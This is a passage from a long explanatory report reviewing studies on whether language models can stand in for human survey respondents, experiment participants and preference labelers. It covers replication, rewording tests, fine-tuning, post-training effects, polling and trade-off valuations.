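| 110 people | just under 78% |
| 4,096 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B | 79.1% |
| 110 people and players simulated by Qwen-2-72B | 79.5% |
| Players simulated by Llama-3-8B after training on the 110 people | 80.1% |

The simulated players did better because there were more of them, but a simulation can easily add players. This is a real success for simulation in predicting human choices in a setting with natural language and some strategy.

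Not every model was a good source of data. Data from 4,096 simulated players gave an accuracy of 76.0% when the simulator was Google's Chat-Bison and 71.9% when it was the untrained Llama-3-8B. A much simpler simulation, based only on how positive the review was, reached 76.6%. Shapira and colleagues found that the useful simulators were those whose choices depended on earlier rounds as people's did, and that reacting to the reviews as people do was not enough. They could establish this only because they had human choices to compare with. Training on data from the 110 people turned Llama-3-8B from the worst simulator into the best.

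The networks trained only on simulated players also gave less reliable probabilities than those trained on people. If such a network predicts an 80% chance that people will go to a hotel, the real share may be quite different, even if most do go. This error matters little for predicting the more likely choice, but a reward model learns its scores from how often people choose each option. Adding the human data to the players simulated by the retrained Llama nearly halved the error without changing the accuracy.

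Choices in the game are also easier to predict than preference judgments. Players have a clear goal, so a model that plays sensibly will often make the same choice as a person, whereas an evaluator who compares two replies to an anxious message has no score to maximize. The network can also use what happened in earlier rounds, but a labeling model usually has no record of the evaluator's earlier choices.

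### AI and human feedback in training

According to Lambert, the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI. In that work, a model used written principles to compare answers, so its labels reflected those principles and were not simply predictions of human preference. Some early studies reported that AI feedback could completely replace human labels, especially when they tested only on chat. Later work used broader tests that included reasoning and found that the best results came from having people label the hard cases and models label the rest.

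Lambert puts a human label at $1 or more and an AI label at less than a cent, so AI labels can be worth using even if they aren't as good. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data as "low-noise and high-bias". More labels can overcome the noise but not the bias. AI companies still treat human data as an important advantage, and Lambert knows of no study that has measured the best balance of human and AI data across many kinds of task.

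More recent comparisons give mixed results. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a small classifier to generate preference labels from a language model's internal activity. Human evaluators then compared models trained on these labels with models trained on the dataset's 50,000 original labels. Under a training method called IPO, the model trained on the classifier's labels won 76.2% of comparisons. Under another method, DPO, it lost to the model trained on the original labels but clearly beat one trained on random labels. The human evaluation was small, but it suggests that a result for AI labels under one training method may not hold under another.

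Xia and colleagues compared training on AI labels, human labels and combinations of the two, for tasks such as summarization and dialogue. They warn that adding a few human labels to AI labels does not generally remove the AI labeler's bias and may reinforce it, because the AI labels outnumber the human ones. When they used the human labels to estimate and subtract that bias, the models came close to those trained entirely on human labels.

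People and AI can also curate preference data together, as they did to train the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). On a separate set of human judgments, these models' agreement with people ranged from 71.0% for the smallest model tested to 81.2% for the largest, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers ran this test because most preference benchmarks use synthetic or automatic labels, so a high score on them may show only that one model agrees with another.

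### People without settled preferences

So far, human labels have served as the standard for judging AI labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human labels are often unsuitable for this role, because people give answers even when they have no real opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were only weakly related. Other research has found that people often form a preference while answering, so the wording or the order of the options can change it. Evaluators may also understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, though each answers consistently.

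Ghafouri and colleagues found in two datasets of human feedback that people's inconsistency was partly systematic. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of this change may be due to losing annotators whose views differed from the rest, but a developer would get noticeably different labels depending on which annotators it kept.

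If this is right, a model's agreement with human labels is weaker evidence that its labels are good than it seems, because the model may have learned to reproduce the same reactions to wording and order that make the human labels unreliable. The model also isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a human label.

The argument has limits, most of which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. People's preferences are probably stable in the many comparisons where one answer is clearly better. An unstable preference can also be real. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ahn and colleagues' retest data also suggest that people have real preferences, since most of the variation between people was stable. Those data came from survey questions, though, and preference datasets rarely ask the same evaluator about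 the same pair twice.

The argument also gives no reason to prefer a model's labels. If people have no preference between two answers, the model has nothing to predict, and its confident label is no better than an evaluator's random choice. Recording no preference would be more accurate. Annotators in the study by He and colleagues chose the neutral option in almost a third of the helpfulness judgments and in an even larger share of the harmlessness judgments. A dataset that forces a choice would record all of these as preferences, whether people or models write the labels. Developers can learn more by repeating some pairs, swapping the order of the answers and allowing ties, all of which require human evaluators.

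### What replicated effects add

A record of reproducing classic experiments adds little to this evidence. A model's response to the disease problem shows how it reacts to gains and losses, but not whether it overvalues long answers. Any number of successful replications could fail to reveal that bias, because none of those experiments would vary the length of an answer.

A replication would be much more informative if the experiment varied the answers that people compare. For example, researchers could pad some answers without changing their content and measure how often people and the model labeler choose them. If padding makes people choose an answer less often and the labeler choose it more often, the experiment has shown directly that the labeler is biased toward padding. Even the direction of the effect is useful evidence, and its size shows how much to correct. Researchers could test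 flattery, confidence or formatting the same way, but they would find only the biases they thought to look for.

People's own behavior also differs from what they want from an AI system. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that people may write short, informal or incomplete answers themselves while preferring an assistant that is patient and thorough. To test this, they trained models on human-written answers and used them to score how human-like a text was. When a human answer was paired with an AI answer, the scores almost always identified the human one, but they poorly predicted which answer people preferred in three preference datasets. Among answers of similar length, the predictions were at or below chance.

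Yuan and colleagues then trained models on people's preferences between answers. The models became better at matching those preferences but assigned lower probability to the answers people actually write, even though people had written all the training text. Preference training can therefore make a model better at judging answers but worse at simulating respondents. A developer who chooses a labeler for its record of simulating people may pass over models that better predict which answers people prefer.

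## New wordings, new situations and new models

A check against people covers one model and the questions that went into the check. A labeler in daily use will meet other sentences and other situations, and its supplier will probably replace it with a newer version before long. Anyone who goes on relying on the old check assumes three kinds of transfer:

- **From a tested wording to another.** The model succeeds if its answers move when a new wording moves people's answers, by about as much, and stay put when people's do.
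- **From a familiar situation to an unfamiliar one.** The model succeeds if its predictions for the new situation are better than a guess made without it.
- **From a tested model to its successor.** The new version succeeds if it matches people at least as well as the old one on the same test, allowing for chance.

### Recall and prediction

A model can reproduce a published effect by recalling the result instead of predicting it. The disease problem probably appears many times in its training text, in papers, textbooks and lecture notes, usually with the result soon after the wording. Training on such text makes the model likely to choose the sure program in the gain version and unlikely to choose it in the loss version. The model will then show the effect when tested, even if it would respond quite differently to a similar choice that nobody has written about. Bose's result, in which a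 framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, looks like recall of this kind.

Researchers can rule out recall of a result by testing a model on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, as with part of the *Nature* archive and Vivalt's forecasts, or on data that never became public, such as Moon and colleagues' noodle experiment. Neither design rules out recall of a nearly identical older study. A model trained on reports of twenty framing experiments may predict the twenty-first quite well, which is useful but doesn't help with a question unlike any that researchers have studied. These tests also expire, because the next model may train on the published results.

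A more direct test is to keep most of the words of a familiar item but change its meaning, so that recall and judgment lead to different answers. But the altered item may confuse people too.

### Small changes in wording

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspect that the scenarios were too similar to the model's training text. They argue that because a language model learns from sequences of words, it should handle new text that resembles its training text, but is not guaranteed to do so when the wording is similar and the meaning has changed.

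They took 30 of the scenarios and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, or in one case a single letter. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. The instructions for both people and models warned that some of the behaviors would seem bizarre but were not errors.

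| Original action | Reworded action | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon | Running on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
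| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

GPT-4o-mini gave different answers for cats and rats, but it still judged killing the rats to be wrong. Its answers barely shifted with the other four changes. The next table gives the results for all 30 scenarios. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments.

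| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Llama and Centaur reacted more than the two GPT models, but only about half as much as people did. Training on psychology experiments made almost no difference here.

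The near-perfect correlations for the original scenarios are also weaker evidence than they look. People rated each of the 30 as either clearly good (2.4 or higher) or clearly bad (−1.96 or lower). A program that gave one score to all the good deeds and another to all the bad ones would correlate with people's ratings at 0.99. The reworded scenarios were harder partly because people's ratings of them fell nearer the middle, where telling good from bad is not enough to predict the ratings closely.

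Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) answered the criticism in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, objecting that many of the rewordings are incoherent. For example, they argue that it is unclear what rescuing a tree from a kitten means, so people's ratings of it are hard to interpret and a model's failure to match them is not a serious fault. They wrote 72 new rewordings, which changed features such as how much harm an action caused or whether it was intentional, and asked 727 Americans to rate the morality of the scenarios and how confusing they were. Models matched people better on scenarios that people found clear, and could to some extent predict which ones people would find confusing.

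The reply that the new wordings are confusing explains some of the failures, but the items about running a marathon on the course and freeing guilty prisoners are clear. People seem to have skimmed as well. They rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection 1.76 on average, which suggests that many of them read it as helping him across. A rewording test therefore needs human answers to the new wording, instead of relying on the experimenter's idea of what it means.

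Dillion and colleagues cite benchmarks in which larger models are less affected by small changes to a prompt, and the models that Schröder and colleagues tested are now old. But a survey from October 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. Some of its statements, such as "I usually resist new ideas", are worded in the opposite direction from the rest. On average, employees' agreement was 2.00 points higher for the positive statements than for the reversed ones. The median gap for 47 ordinary language models was 1.20 points, perhaps partly because models avoid the ends of the scale.

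The audit also covered "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for each possible answer. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, responded to most negated statements as if they were positive. Its average answer to the statement about resisting new ideas was 3.86 out of 5, while the employees' average was 1.86. Models can also be too sensitive to wording. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite an earlier study in which changes in wording affected models' answers but not people's.

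A model that matches people on one question about a situation may not match them on another. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, described a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the physician's moral character across these cases as people did, but portrayed the whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. A hospital that used these models to predict how staff would judge a colleague's motives for whistleblowing would get too favorable an answer, even if it had checked that the models matched people's judgments of character.

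The models don't reliably indicate when they are wrong, either. Dillion and colleagues found that models' estimates of their own error were poorly calibrated, although the models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree with one another. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), an earlier reply to the 2023 study, argued that human participants are indispensable. As Schröder and colleagues summarize the point, even if a model mimics people in almost every case, researchers need human data to be sure that it does so in the case at hand.

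### Studies that were not in the training set

Fine-tuning might help a model predict answers in unfamiliar situations. The largest test of this for social science uses SocSci210, the collection of 210 experiments that Kolluri and colleagues built. They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40, measuring how far the predicted distribution of answers was from the real one for each question in each condition.

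| Predictor, 40 unseen studies | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| A random resample of the human answers | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen did no better than spreading the answers evenly. Fine-tuning reduced its distance by 26% (not 36%, as stated earlier), which closed two thirds of the gap between an even spread and the human resample. The fine-tuned model also beat GPT-4o, which is presumably much larger.

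"Unseen" here means that Kolluri and colleagues kept the study out of the fine-tuning. The experiments come from a public archive, so the original models may already have been trained on some of the materials or results. Qwen did so badly before fine-tuning that recall can't have helped it much, but recall may have raised GPT-4o's score.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested smaller departures from the training data. The table shows how the best fine-tuned version of a second model, Llama 3 8B, performed on each kind.

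| What was new | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Human resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition in a study used for training | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| A question in a study used for training | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| The whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.125 |

The improvement shrinks from 71% to 49% to 30% as the new case moves further from the training data. When only the condition was new, the predictions were closer to the human answers than a resample of those answers usually was. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models can partly predict how a change in the stimulus shifts the answers but often get the starting point wrong. Human data on the same question supply that starting point. This is the contrast-and-level problem again, so a few human answers from the new setting may be more useful than many from other settings.

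Most of the gain came from the first 10% of participants, and adding more from the same studies helped little. This may be because the models are small. Fine-tuning also lowered Qwen's accuracy on individual answers from 72.9 to 69.5, and, as the reanalysis by Ahn and colleagues found, the fine-tuned models explained very little of how people differ in new studies. All the data are American and all the questions have fixed answers, so the results don't show how these models would perform outside the United States or on open questions.

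### Centaur on altered tasks

Centaur's developers made a bolder claim, that it could predict and simulate behavior in any experiment that words can describe. Its training data consist mainly of repeated decisions, such as choosing again and again between two options that pay out at different rates. *Centaur* (2024) reports tests on tasks that differ from these in stages. One kept a familiar task but replaced its cover story with one about magic carpets. Another, called Maggie's farm, offered three options where the training data had two. For each choice a person made, the researchers recorded how much probability the model had given it beforehand. Their scores correspond to these typical probabilities:

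| Predictor | Magic carpets | Maggie's farm |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 60% | 66% |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 53% | 54% |
| A cognitive model built by psychologists | 54% | 38% |

Centaur made the best predictions in both cases, so what it had learned carried over to a new story and a new number of options. But *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that Centaur explains from just under 10% to over 90% of the variation in people's behavior, depending on the task.

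These scores come from predicting a person's next choice from all of that person's earlier ones, which is easier than simulating a person from scratch. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until they swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, because players mostly stay with the machine that pays. If the same program plays by itself, it keeps using the first machine after the swap.

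Centaur had something like this problem. It predicted choices in the slot machine task better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama's play looked more human. In a second task from the training set, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. The third task, sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice, was not in the training set. Centaur made many more errors than people on this task, and a simple model designed for it beat Centaur at both predicting and playing.

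Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the instructions instead. They took four of the tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and tested three versions of each. One had no instructions, one had only the record of choices, and one told the model always to choose J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or told it to choose J, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. It did better with the real instructions than with any of these versions, so it makes some use of them.

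Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, since a participant who obeyed the false instruction would have chosen J every time. This conclusion is too strong, because the prompt also contained the person's real choices, which were not all J, and a good predictor should infer from them that the person was not following the instruction. But the experiment does show how much of Centaur's accuracy can come from patterns in earlier choices, and someone who wants to know how people would respond to a new situation has no earlier choices to give the model.

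A simulation can still be useful if its results are later checked against human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed fifty experiments on how people choose between options, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments not used to build them, and report that such theories can generalize to people.

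### What changes when the model does

The evidence suggests that newer models simulate people less well than older ones, although they are better at most other things. This applies at least to commercially available models.

Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training changes a model's fit with human behavior. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They compared base models from three open families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions, using the probability each model assigned to participants' actual responses.

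The base model matched people's answers better than its post-trained version in almost every pair. On a standardized scale where 0.2 counts as a small difference, the average drop was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. The drop was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Training for correct answers probably hurts the match on reasoning by removing the shortcuts and mistakes that people make. Post-trained models also tend to be too sure of one answer, but this can't fully explain the drop, because their most likely answers also matched people's less often.

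Across four generations of Qwen, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16. Because the base models improved over the same period, each new assistant isn't necessarily worse than the one before, but people who use it to simulate respondents may not benefit from the base model's improvements. Adding personas, with facts such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 and did not make up for the loss.

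Yuan and colleagues offer one reason for such a loss. If a model has learned to give the various answers to a question about as often as people do, training that favors some answers over others must move it away from that mix, whichever answers it favors. In their experiments, favoring the answers people liked least and assigning the same weights to answers at random both also made the models fit human writing worse. Training directly on what people wrote did most to restore the fit. The second stage of training therefore doesn't have to be harmful. Binz and colleagues found the same with Centaur, a post-trained model whose fit to people improved by 0.28 on tasks from Psych-201 that it had not trained on.

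Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared assistants with their direct successors in 10 product lines that had a new release since their previous audit. They gave each model the profiles of 100 of the Lithuanian employees, including age, education and position, and asked it to answer the 68 survey questions as each person would. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by combining five comparisons with the real data, such as the spread of the answers and the correlations between questions. The newest release scored lower than its predecessor in eight product lines, about the same in one and higher in one. Five of the eight drops were larger than chance would explain, but the gain was not.

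Three of the 10 lines also switched to a model of a different size class. These are the other seven:

| Earlier release | Score | Newest release | Score | Change without the noisiest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.74 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.71 | −0.01 |
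| Grok 4.3 | 0.71 | Grok 4.7 | 0.61 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.78 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.64 | GLM 5.3 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

The last column leaves out a component that compares how far engagement at work accounts for the link between employees' attitudes to change and their performance. This component is very unstable with only 100 respondents, and it produced most of the large drop for Claude Opus. Without it, the changes are mostly small, but nine of the 10 lines still went down. The newer models' answers also varied less, with a typical spread 46% as large as the human spread, compared with 56% for the older models.

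Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's result is enough to reject the assumption that an upgrade is safe. A company that validated its simulated respondents on Claude Opus 4.8 would need to validate them again for Opus 5.5. But one questionnaire in one country can't establish that new models are generally worse at simulating people. The researchers ran the models with little or no reasoning before the answer, and they describe the comparison of releases as exploratory. The score is also too coarse at this sample size to rank the best models against a second group of real people.

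A model that is worse at simulating people may still be better at forecasting, because forecasts like those in Vivalt's study don't require the model to imitate anyone. Dillion and colleagues found that asking a model what share of people would give each answer reproduces the range of human answers better than asking it the question itself many times. Neither Psych-201 nor the audit tested such forecasts, so their results don't show whether newer models have become worse at them.

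### AI behavior that people have not met

Many preferences that matter for training AI systems concern situations that are new to almost everyone. Suppose an AI agent that manages a family's finances discovers that one parent is hiding debts from the other. It could carry on, refuse to continue, or tell the other parent. The developer has to train the agent to respond in some way, and would like to know which response people want.

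Evidence from familiar experiments is weakest here because all three kinds of transfer have to work at once. The question is almost by definition a new wording, and it may resemble the rewordings of Schröder and colleagues, with "an AI agent" replacing the person in a familiar sentence about an accountant or a family friend. Some research in moral psychology suggests that people react more harshly to a machine than to a human who causes the same harm, so the replacement can change the answer. A model that applies people's view of the accountant to the agent would repeat GPT-4o-mini's mistake with the marathon.

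Training text also contains little about what people choose in such a situation, because few people have been in it. It contains instead fiction about AI, opinion pieces, and companies' statements about how their products should behave. Post-training may then teach the model a position on the subject, so when it answers as a member of the public, its answer may be closer to its developer's policy than to public opinion. This may be why Peng and colleagues' twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they represented. Switching to an older model that fits people better won't help if its training ended before agents of this kind existed.

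Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for one, so the people whose answers the model should predict may not have an answer yet. Someone who has never used a financial agent may say that it should tell the other parent, then change their mind after thinking about their own privacy, and again after living with such an agent for a month. A developer has to decide which of these answers to predict. Most of the experiments that models have reproduced measure the first, a quick response to a short text. When people have no settled view, that response probably depends more on how the question describes the agent, and models have trouble predicting how such differences in wording change people's answers.

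Models have still done well on some new tests. GPT-4's predictions remained accurate on unpublished experiments, several models tracked people's choices of noodle brand in data that had never been public, and models matched people fairly well on new moral scenarios as long as these were clear. These tests were new but involved familiar subjects, as do many questions about AI. The case of the hidden debts involves loyalty, honesty and privacy, which people have written about a great deal, so a model's prediction of which considerations will change the average answer deserves some weight. Its estimate of how many people would want the agent to speak up deserves less.

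The SocSci210 results also suggest a way to extrapolate less. Its models did best when they had human answers from the same study and only the condition was new. A developer could ask people about cases where the agent finds hidden debts, an unpaid tax bill or a secret gift, then train a model on their answers to predict how they would respond to a gambling habit. The developer would still be extrapolating from ordinary survey experiments to AI behavior, but much less than from the disease problem.

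## Predicting what groups of stakeholders would choose

Suppose a town council wants to replace two bus lines with minibuses that residents book through an app, and uses a language model to predict how residents would react. The council needs to know what share of residents would support the change. It also needs to know who would oppose it, because people who depend on the buses would lose more than people who never take them. Even if the model predicted all of this perfectly, the council would still have to decide whether it may go ahead without asking residents.

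### Shares of the whole population

The Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

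The size of such errors depends heavily on the question. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) describes a simulation called THESEUS that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Newspapers publish approval ratings every week, so a model can get them right without being able to predict opinion on anything else. The council's question about minibuses is more like the questions on which THESEUS made larger errors.

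Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a poll of real people, ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error by about two thirds. Adding simulated respondents can't correct a mistake that the model makes about all of them.

Morris and colleagues published their results through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. But Verasight has also tested simulations against election results, which no pollster controls. Its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that across 14 races, simulated survey data missed the margin between the two parties by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day, with large misses given extra weight in both figures. The simulation did worse, though not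 drastically, and 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) reports more favorable results from Chile. It compared 189,696 simulated profiles with a survey of a random sample of Chileans and found accuracy above 90% on questions about trust. Accuracy varied substantially between questions, though, so a good result on trust would give the council little evidence of accuracy on transport.

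### Asking for the spread of answers

Some of the error comes from how researchers question the model. A model that gives the most likely answer for every simulated resident makes a divided group look unanimous. Researchers could instead ask for the probability of each answer.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared the two methods. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to two surveys, one on social attitudes in the United States and one on values in 63 countries. They used one prompt to ask for a single answer from the person described, and another to ask for the probability that this person would choose each option. They then averaged these probabilities over all the profiles. The table shows how far the resulting distributions were from the human ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

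| Survey | One answer per profile | Probabilities for each profile |
|---|---|---|
| US social attitudes | 0.056 to 0.090 | 0.011 to 0.023 |
| Values in 63 countries | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.037 to 0.046 |

Asking models for probabilities produced answers much closer to people's in both surveys. The bottom right figure excludes the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which gave unusable replies 85% of the time when asked for probabilities on the values survey.

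Chen and colleagues describe the best US results as "essentially the human distribution", which overstates the match. If people split 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.011 to 0.023 corresponds to an error of roughly 12 to 17 points. This is much better than the 25 to 35 points that the single-answer distances would imply, but it could still turn the majority into a minority.

The setup can also push the error in the other direction. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used 29 preference tests that organizations had run on UXtweak, an online research platform. In these tests, 2,073 participants were given a total of 78 choices between designs such as app screens, menus and illustrations. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the same images and had it simulate the participants in two ways, either writing answers for 20 people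 at a time from a description of the whole audience or playing one person at a time.

| | People | Whole audience | One person at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of choices (1 = all designs equally popular) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Choices where the distribution clearly differed from people's | | 44% | 91% |

Playing one person at a time made people look far more united than they were, while describing the audience made them look somewhat more divided. A council using the first method might think nearly everyone wanted the minibuses, while one using the second might conclude that residents had no strong preference when they did. Adding details about the audience's demographics and personality made almost no difference.

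### The most popular option

Decision-makers often only need to know which option most people prefer. GPT-4.1 picked the same favorite design as the participants in 53% of the 78 choices. The simulated audience chose an average of 2.6 different designs per task, which suggests that random guessing would have been right around 40% of the time. On average, 53% of the designs had the same rank in the simulated and real results. GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model, matched the participants' favorite in 65% of the choices. The researchers found no significant improvement, but 78 choices are too few to rule one out.

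These scores probably understate what the models can do. Each test had about 70 participants, so when two designs were close, a second group might have chosen a different favorite. The study doesn't measure how often that would happen. All three authors are affiliated with UXtweak's research arm, and UXtweak's business includes tests with real people. Still, a company that followed GPT-4.1 would have missed its users' favorite design almost half the time.

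The results are much better in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 28 short stories describing a person's work, family, friendships and death, and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed people two stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs of stories before the researchers published the human results, so it could not have recalled them.

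Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. A model can match a person's choices more often than another person does, even when it has no information about the individual, because people are inconsistent and some have unusual preferences. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time.

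Abdel Haq and colleagues used these figures to separate inconsistency from real disagreement. They assumed that people sometimes answer at random and otherwise choose the life they truly prefer. On that assumption, an average of 80% of people truly prefer the same life in each pair. The model picked the life most people preferred in an estimated 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning first. These estimates have a standard error of about 12 points, so the true rates could be noticeably lower or close to 100%.

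This strongly supports using a model to predict what most people want, at least on subjects that people have written about as much as work, family and death. GPT-5.4 could usually identify the life that four in five people preferred, but personal information didn't help it identify the people who disagreed. The researchers gave the model each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like money, risk and work. Neither addition meaningfully improved its predictions.

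### Trade-offs and risky choices

Most policies involve trade-offs, so a public body may need to know how much of one thing people would give up for another. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work. The table shows the value that GPT-5.4's choices imply for a small improvement in each, scaled so that people's own valuation is $1,000.

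| | Longer life | Less hardship at work |
|---|---|---|
| People | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | about $1,450 | about $690 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | about $2,270 | about $1,750 |

The estimates are imprecise, and only the reasoning model's valuation of a longer life clearly differs from people's. But errors of this size could reverse a decision. If a safety measure cost each person $1,300 and people valued it at $1,000, both versions of the model would recommend it. Reasoning brought the model closer to people on which life they preferred but apparently further from them on how much they would pay, so picking the version that better matched people's choices would have led to worse valuations.

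The order of the stories also mattered. People slightly favored the story they saw first. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it favored the second, and its bias was about five times as strong as theirs. The researchers could correct for the bias because they had varied the order, but a council that asked the model once would not notice it.

Models' errors are more systematic when they predict choices involving risk. Many people would take a sure $40 over an even chance of winning $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average and so has the higher expected payoff. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this type. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that maximized the expected payoff, while people's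 real choices correlated with that choice at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61.

Turning off the reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions much less rational, lowering their correlation with the best choice to 0.28. It also lowered their correlation with people's choices, to 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions of how monkeys would choose between the gambles were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to people's actual choices.

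An official may well find such a prediction convincing even if it is wrong, because it can match how people expect others to decide. Liu and colleagues also tested what models infer about a person's preferences from the person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally.

These models date from 2024, but the problem also appears in newer ones, such as the mathematical reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested and the twins that Peng and colleagues built with GPT-4.1. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the twin study, the twins copied people's irrational behavior only when they cited classic research from their training data. In practice, a model that predicts that households will minimize their average cost will overestimate how many would sign up for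 an electricity tariff that is cheaper on average but occasionally produces a very high bill.

### Differences between groups

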